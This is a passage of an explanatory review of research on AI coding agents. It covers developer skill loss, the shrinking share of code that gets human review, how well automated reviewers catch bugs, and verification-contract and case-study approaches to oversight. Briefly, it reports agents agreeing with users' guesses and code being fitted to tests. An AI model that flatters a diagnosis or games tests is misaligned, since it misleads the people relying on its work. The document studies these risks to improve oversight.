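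The researchers randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone could search the web. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to work as fast as possible. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Afterward, they took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

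Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The effect was fairly large (Cohen's *d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01). The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but this difference was not statistically significant, although four people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task.

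The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people who had it) and had to resolve them on their own. The explanation is plausible, but they hadn't planned to break the results down by question type, so it needs confirmation.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six groups:

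| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
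| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored almost as well as people without the assistant. The four who handed their debugging to the assistant were the slowest and scored lowest, but participants chose how to work, so these four may have done so because they were already struggling. The groups are also very small. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked their agent for explanations scored below average, so the evidence doesn't establish that asking for explanations protects learning.

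Twenty-nine of the 52 participants had at least seven years of coding experience, though The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes them as mostly junior. People without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience, so even senior people evidently learned less about a library that was new to them when they used the assistant.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that they may do more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task needs to do a third more of them to learn the same amount. The two minutes saved in the experiment are far too little time for that. Goedecke objects that half the AI group spent time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and that the others were 25% faster. He still suspects there is no real substitute for working through a codebase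 slowly.

A chat assistant also leaves more for people to do than an agent does. Shen and Tamkin reasonably expect an agent to reduce learning further, but they didn't test one. They also gave their quiz straight after the tasks. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) retested students after 48 hours, and those who had used ChatGPT still remembered less than those who had worked without AI (39% against 52%).

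### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Engineers who ran automated factories faced this problem long before programmers did. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process removes the practice its human supervisors need. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

She argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill at controlling the process and enough knowledge to diagnose the fault, and both come from doing the work. Control skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also build that knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone isn't enough. Yet the operator has to step in when the process behaves abnormally,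 which takes more skill than running it normally.

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. The same concern applies to software. Böckeler could recognise the Docker fault because she had dealt with it herself many times.

The part of the argument about diagnosis applies to developers too, because finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault depends on knowledge that people gain by finding causes. Other parts don't apply. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while a developer can usually stop the agent, read for an hour and restore an earlier version. Developers also don't need the fine physical timing that operators lose first.

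Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. They should practise general strategies, because nobody can simulate unforeseen faults. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. Goedecke similarly thinks programmers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their own code.

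### Whether experienced developers lose skill

The Next Web distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from never-skilling, in which novices never become good. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some support to the worry about novices, because it shows that people learned less about one library in about an hour. It can't show that a developer who has debugged programs for 15 years will lose the ability after three years of supervising agents.

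*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) has the longest record of programmers, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study inferred it from users' submissions, on the assumption that someone who gets code from an assistant would solve more problems on the first attempt and make fewer quick debugging retries.

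Among ordinary users after ChatGPT's release, those who showed this pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. The association was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had reached elite contests that prohibit AI. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift toward the pattern was associated with slightly higher team scores (*p* = 0.055). Yao suggests that these contestants used AI to support their practice, while others used it to avoid practising. But programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they improve, which could explain the contest result without any AI use.

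These are people still learning to compete, not professionals losing a skill they once had. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Most (82%) said they spent less time writing code, and the balance of their work had moved toward checking it. Bainbridge would worry about this change, but the study measured the engineers' perceptions of their work, not their ability. The questionnaires also covered skill development, but the paper doesn't report those answers.

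A study of colonoscopies that Yao cites suggests that experts can get worse at working without AI after they start using it. In procedures done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterward. But Yao also cites an experiment in which senior patent lawyers who had drafted with AI for three months did better than a control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and more of them did either well or badly.

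Bainbridge's argument therefore remains plausible but unproven for experienced developers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the question is hard to settle because controlled experiments can measure what people learn but are small, while usage data covers huge numbers of people but doesn't show what they learned. Answering it would require testing the same developers without AI every year or so and comparing those who had delegated most of their work with those who hadn't.

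### Teaching people to check an agent

Some universities teach these skills. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from 2026, warns students against asking an agent to confirm their own diagnosis, because agreeing is the easiest response. If a student suspects that a search page shows old results because of its cache, a store of recent answers, the recommended prompt asks the agent for the strongest evidence that the bug is *not* in the cache, the assumption the answer depends on, and a command that would test it.

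The test in the slides runs the same search twice. With the cache on, the search returns version 41 of a record, which is out of date. With the cache bypassed, it returns the current version, 42. If the second search had also returned version 41, the diagnosis would have been wrong. The actual result is consistent with the diagnosis but, according to the slides, doesn't prove it.

UT Austin also separates approving a plan from accepting the result. Before the agent edits anything, students should decide what evidence would make them accept the work. Otherwise, they may accept it just because they liked the plan. For live systems, they learn to limit which programs the agent can run, which files it can change and which outside services it can reach.

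*When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) describes a course that began with prompt writing and by its eighth week had moved on to reviewing and testing an agent's changes. Students had to explicitly adopt a change, override it, or record that they couldn't verify it. The last option seems especially useful, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) would add mutation testing, working out expected results, and restoring a system after a bad change.

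There is much less evidence about whether such teaching works. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cautions that the spread of agents is not evidence that they improve education. The most encouraging evidence is indirect. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice alone may explain that. Still, a teacher could easily plant errors in an agent's work and show students which ones they missed, a simple version of Bainbridge's simulator.

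### Programming expertise or specification and testing

If agents write most of the code, people may mainly need to say precisely what it should do and test whether it does. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two discussions among researchers and practitioners, who saw verification becoming more important as agents take over implementation. The best quantitative evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

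Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Users the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case.

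Using these figures to argue that programming skill no longer matters has two problems. Passing tests count as evidence of success, so code with a silent defect could be counted as a verified success. The model also rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code afterward.

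Specifying and testing also take more programming knowledge than they appear to. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants had the requirements in front of them, but those who knew Python better found more of the defects. Balepur and colleagues' students tended to show better comprehension if they had more background skill, even though the agent made their finished websites about equally good. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the greatest productivity gains and the greatest difficulty reviewing an agent's work.

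The skills needed depend on what is being checked. For the daily sales report, knowing the rule about midnight orders and choosing a sample that tests it matter more than fluency in Python, and the accountant could do both. Tests of the report's output wouldn't reveal a duplicate component, an unnecessary input or a command that deletes the order history. Finding those errors still depends mainly on programming expertise, and they matter more as the code grows and other people depend on it.

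## Who checks when there is too much to read

People with these skills can read only so much code in a day, and agents have greatly increased the amount waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

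Between January and April 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Pull requests that received | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
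| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in the total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number without any human review therefore rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of them. The other human reviews were approvals without comment, which may or may not have involved careful reading.

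He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI tools, and not all of the doubling came from them; the researchers' main estimate of the gain linked to AI use is 1.46-fold.

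Human review is also limited in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review and only about 16% had a recorded review by a person. Maintainers may have looked at some of the pull requests without a recorded human review but left no comment.

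### The case for ending mandatory review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that a person should no longer have to read every change before it merges. Review is supposed to find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and a change can wait more than a day for a reviewer's response. Monperrus thinks agents can do all of this work more cheaply. A person usually reads a diff, while an agent can consult the whole file, the tests and the project's history, then write a fix and run it.

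The argument is most persuasive about the human reviewer. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines, and a busy person will tend to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. The review then appears to make the code safer but does little to. Faster agents make this worse by leaving less time to review each change. A company that insists on human review could therefore lose the speed of AI coding without getting better software.

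The experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Kaufman and colleagues support this, since programmers often missed silent defects and accepted incorrect assertions.

Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code that a named person must answer for, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. Agents would also pass a change to a person when they were uncertain about it.

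The last exception is broader than it looks, because an agent has no reason to be uncertain about a requirement it doesn't know exists, such as the shop's unwritten rule about midnight orders. Monperrus's plan for spreading knowledge is also doubtful. An agent can write an explanation for every merge, but somebody still has to read and understand it.

The paper presents no new data. Its evidence on automated review dates from 2022 and 2023, and its newer evidence comes mainly from SWE-bench, where agents repair bugs that someone has already described. Noticing a bug that nobody has described is a different task, and researchers have since measured it directly.

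### What automated reviewers catch

A reviewer's recall is the share of real bugs it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents found a known bug in 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. The agents could explore the project but weren't told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 included the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

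The researchers also report that people alone catch 50% of these bugs and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. Both figures follow from how they built the test. Half the bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and the other half had got past them. The agent found 64.2% of the second half, which gives

50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

The agent caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed. But it also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, and these would go unnoticed if the agent replaced human review.

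Agents' results were up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two very large private codebases than on the public projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, so a reviewer more often needed to know about the rest of the system. Agents also did worse on large changes. The researchers estimate from their model that an agent with a 70% chance of finding a bug would have about a 58% chance if the change were one standard deviation larger and otherwise similar. Agents were better than people at catching severe bugs but worse at catching maintainability problems.

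*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best automated review systems it tested caught only about a third of 174 known defects. Its results agree fairly well with those of Yang and colleagues where the two can be compared. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the defects at best in *CR-Bench-v2*, and 33.4% of the comparable bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. *CR-Bench-v2* seems much less favourable to automated review mostly because of its choice of models and bugs. The systems it tested used older or smaller models, and every defect had survived until after the merge.

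Precision is harder to measure, because a report that doesn't match the known bug may describe another real one. Pereira and colleagues counted how many comments were useful, including sensible suggestions about other matters. Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 78.0% on this measure but caught only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judges its review tool by whether the comments seem helpful could easily miss how few defects it catches.

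*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If people have to investigate every complaint, false alarms use up some of the attention the automated reviewer was supposed to save.

### Why a second reviewer may miss the same error

A second review helps most when the two reviewers miss different things, but a reviewing agent may miss the same error as the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the agent that wrote the code decided that a midnight order belongs to both days. A reviewer that receives the same conversation starts from that decision and the argument for it. A fresh session removes the conversation, but the same model may misread an ambiguous request the same way again. A different model might read the request differently, but it still won't have a rule that the request leaves out.

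Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured the overlap with 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Reviewing in a fresh session, the same model found 56 of the errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about

150 × (94/150) × (86/150) ≈ 54

In fact, both missed 65. Models from different companies can therefore share more misses than chance would produce, though some errors may be hard for any reviewer.

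Using different models still reduced the overlap between reviews. When the same model did both reviews, 52–62% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with 37–46% when different models did them. The differences between reviews by the same model also count against Monperrus's claim that agent reviews are deterministic. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer.

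Song's precision figures were low (21–35%), partly because a correct report of an error that had not been planted counted as a false positive. The whole experiment is weak evidence because only ten of the 30 items were code, software matched the findings to the planted errors without a human check, and some records are incomplete.

The evidence that a fresh session helps is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, cites a study of 14 open models without extended reasoning. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when these were presented as someone else's. But in Song's later analysis, a fresh session improved a combined score for precision and recall by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

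*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that review by a different model can also make code worse. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then reviewed and rewrote their own and each other's solutions without running the code.

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
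| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13 that had been correct. Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's solutions a lot, but they were still slightly worse than Claude's own unreviewed solutions and cost about twice as much. On these tasks, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it came from another company. GPT-5.5 could break correct solutions only because it was allowed to replace the code. A reviewer that only reports a problem, with an input that demonstrates it, lets the author or a person reject a false alarm.

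### Checking evidence instead of code

Sion and April agree with Monperrus that people can't read everything agents write, but they don't want agents to approve changes. They propose that a person should examine independent evidence about the code and then decide whether to release it. The process begins with what they call a Verification Contract, which states what must be shown before release. For the sales report, a contract might look like this:

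| Part of the contract | Sales report |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Every order counts toward exactly one day |
| Guarantee | Reports for neighbouring days never share or omit an order |
| Required evidence | Tests that include orders at midnight and fail if `<` becomes `<=` |
| Open question | Which time zone decides when midnight is? |

The work then proceeds in five steps:

1. A person approves the contract before any code exists.
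2. A verifying agent writes tests from the specification without seeing the program, and nobody may change these tests afterward.
3. The verifying agent reads the program and adds tests aimed at its weak points, partly by breaking the code on purpose.
4. When a test fails, the author agent receives the input, the wrong result and the guarantee it violates. It doesn't see the test itself, which makes it harder to fit the code to the test.
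5. A report marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and a person decides.

The contract grows with the number of requirements rather than the number of lines of code, so Sion and April expect it to stay readable when the code doesn't. This is plausible for the sales report, whose rule fits in one sentence. But a large system might need a contract too long to read carefully, particularly if an agent drafts it.

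Their experiment with planted faults tested only part of this. Independent tests from both phases detected 95.4% of the faults on average, while the author agent's own tests detected 85.1%. Some of that gain may come from the verifying agent having more attempts to strengthen its tests. When a model from another provider did the verifying, the detection rate was also 85.1%, perhaps because that model was weaker rather than because it came from another provider.

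The author agent's finished programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the experiment could show whether the process blocks good releases but not whether it stops bad ones. A rule that any failed test stops a release would have blocked 14 of the 15 programs. Much of this came from a fault in the researchers' test software, but the rule would still have blocked 8 after they fixed it. A person would therefore need to examine the failures instead of just accepting the verdict.

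Nobody has tested the parts that involve people. The experiment produced no contracts or reports that someone could use to make a release decision. The verifying agents raised useful questions about gaps in the specification. But they never asked whether an administrator may read every document, which is an example question in Sion and April's sample contract, so the person approving a contract has to think of what is missing from it.

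### A healthcare platform whose operator didn't read the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who already works in a similar way. She operates a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking support at a healthcare practice. She built it with coding agents and has no formal training in software engineering. The researchers interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

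She controlled the decisions with lasting consequences. She approved each approach before an agent wrote the code, tried the result on a private copy of the system, and approved every change to the live one. The agents couldn't reach live data. A second agent reviewed each change in a fresh session, and she could order wider audits or ask models from several providers for independent advice. Agents could suggest lessons for future sessions, but only the ones she approved went into the project's rules.

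She also tested her tests by recreating a fault and checking that the relevant test failed. Confirmed bugs led to searches for similar ones and to new tests. When the researchers compared her checks with four outside security references that she hadn't used to build them, the checks covered 69 of 84 items (82.1%). This is impressive for someone without training, but having checks for a topic doesn't guarantee that the software has no faults in that area.

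The most useful findings concern checks that appeared to work but didn't:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 88 of 100 checks pass, two fail and ten never run, such a report shows 98%.
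- One monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

She could judge a scheduling page by using it, but she couldn't see whether a backup would restore or an audit had finished, so she relied on software to check. The clearest failures occurred in those areas. An experienced engineer might have insisted on restoring a backup to test it. Ferris and Bonilla recommend asking whether a check measures the intended outcome, whether it ran, whether missing results are visible, and what it can do if it is wrong.

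One case can show that this way of working is possible and how it can fail, but not that the platform is secure, legally compliant, or less prone to defects than one whose code an engineer had read. The researchers don't count how many bugs the reviewing agents caught, and nobody knows how many they missed. The agents that routinely reviewed the code also came from the same model family as the agents that wrote it.

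### Which changes still need an expert

Willison (2026) wrote in August that the key skill is to instruct an agent confidently and then confidently verify the change. Verifying sometimes means reading every line, but he thinks "eyeballing" all the code was never the most effective way to validate it. He is right for questions about behaviour, because running the sales report with an order placed at midnight is quicker and more reliable than studying the condition. Reading is still the better way to notice a duplicate component or an unnecessary permission.

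How closely an expert should look depends on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely the available tests are to expose it. A rough calculation combines these. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious error, *m* the chance that the tests and automated reviewers miss it, *d* the chance that the expert finds it, and *H* the cost of the error in hours of work. A review that takes *C* hours is worthwhile on average if

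*p* × *m* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Suppose *p* is 5%, *m* is 30%, *d* is 40% and the review takes half an hour. Reviewing is worthwhile if the error would waste more than about 83 hours. If no available test could expose the error, *m* is 100% and the threshold falls to 25 hours. Few teams know these numbers, and an error that every automated check missed is probably harder than average for a person to find too. But the calculation shows why applying one fixed rule to every change wastes reviewers' attention.

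Whether a team can undo a change affects *H* a great deal, and so does how quickly anyone would notice the error. The double-counted order is easy to fix, but it could distort the shop's accounts for months first. Applied to the shop, this gives roughly the following:

| Change | Can the shop undo it? | Strength of available tests | What the expert should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on an internal page | Yes, in minutes | Looking at the page is enough | Little or nothing |
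| Condition in the daily report | Yes, once someone notices | Strong if they include a midnight order | The rule and the expected results |
| Automatic refunds | Only partly, once money has gone out | Good for known cases | The code, the tests and the limits on amounts |
| Access to customers' data | No, if data leaks | They cover only the requests someone thought of | Every line that grants access |
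| Deleting old order records | Only from a working backup | A trial on a copy helps | The exact command, and a restored backup |
| Tests, monitors or approval rules | Yes, but errors may pass unnoticed meanwhile | Weak, because these are the checks | Every change, preferably with a planted fault |

The one-line change to a test in the last row is easy to underestimate. The healthcare case shows how a faulty check can keep producing reassuring results, and the invented run went wrong in the same place.

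Automated reviewers also find fewer bugs in large changes. The developer can ask the agent to split a large change before review, and to put a risky line in a separate diff from routine edits.

Some ordinary changes still need a human reader, since people are better at noticing code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review, and to keep track of what people no longer read. A team could also give an expert a random sample of those unread changes. If the expert reads 60 and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. If the expert would notice only 40% of such errors, the rate could be as high as about 12%.
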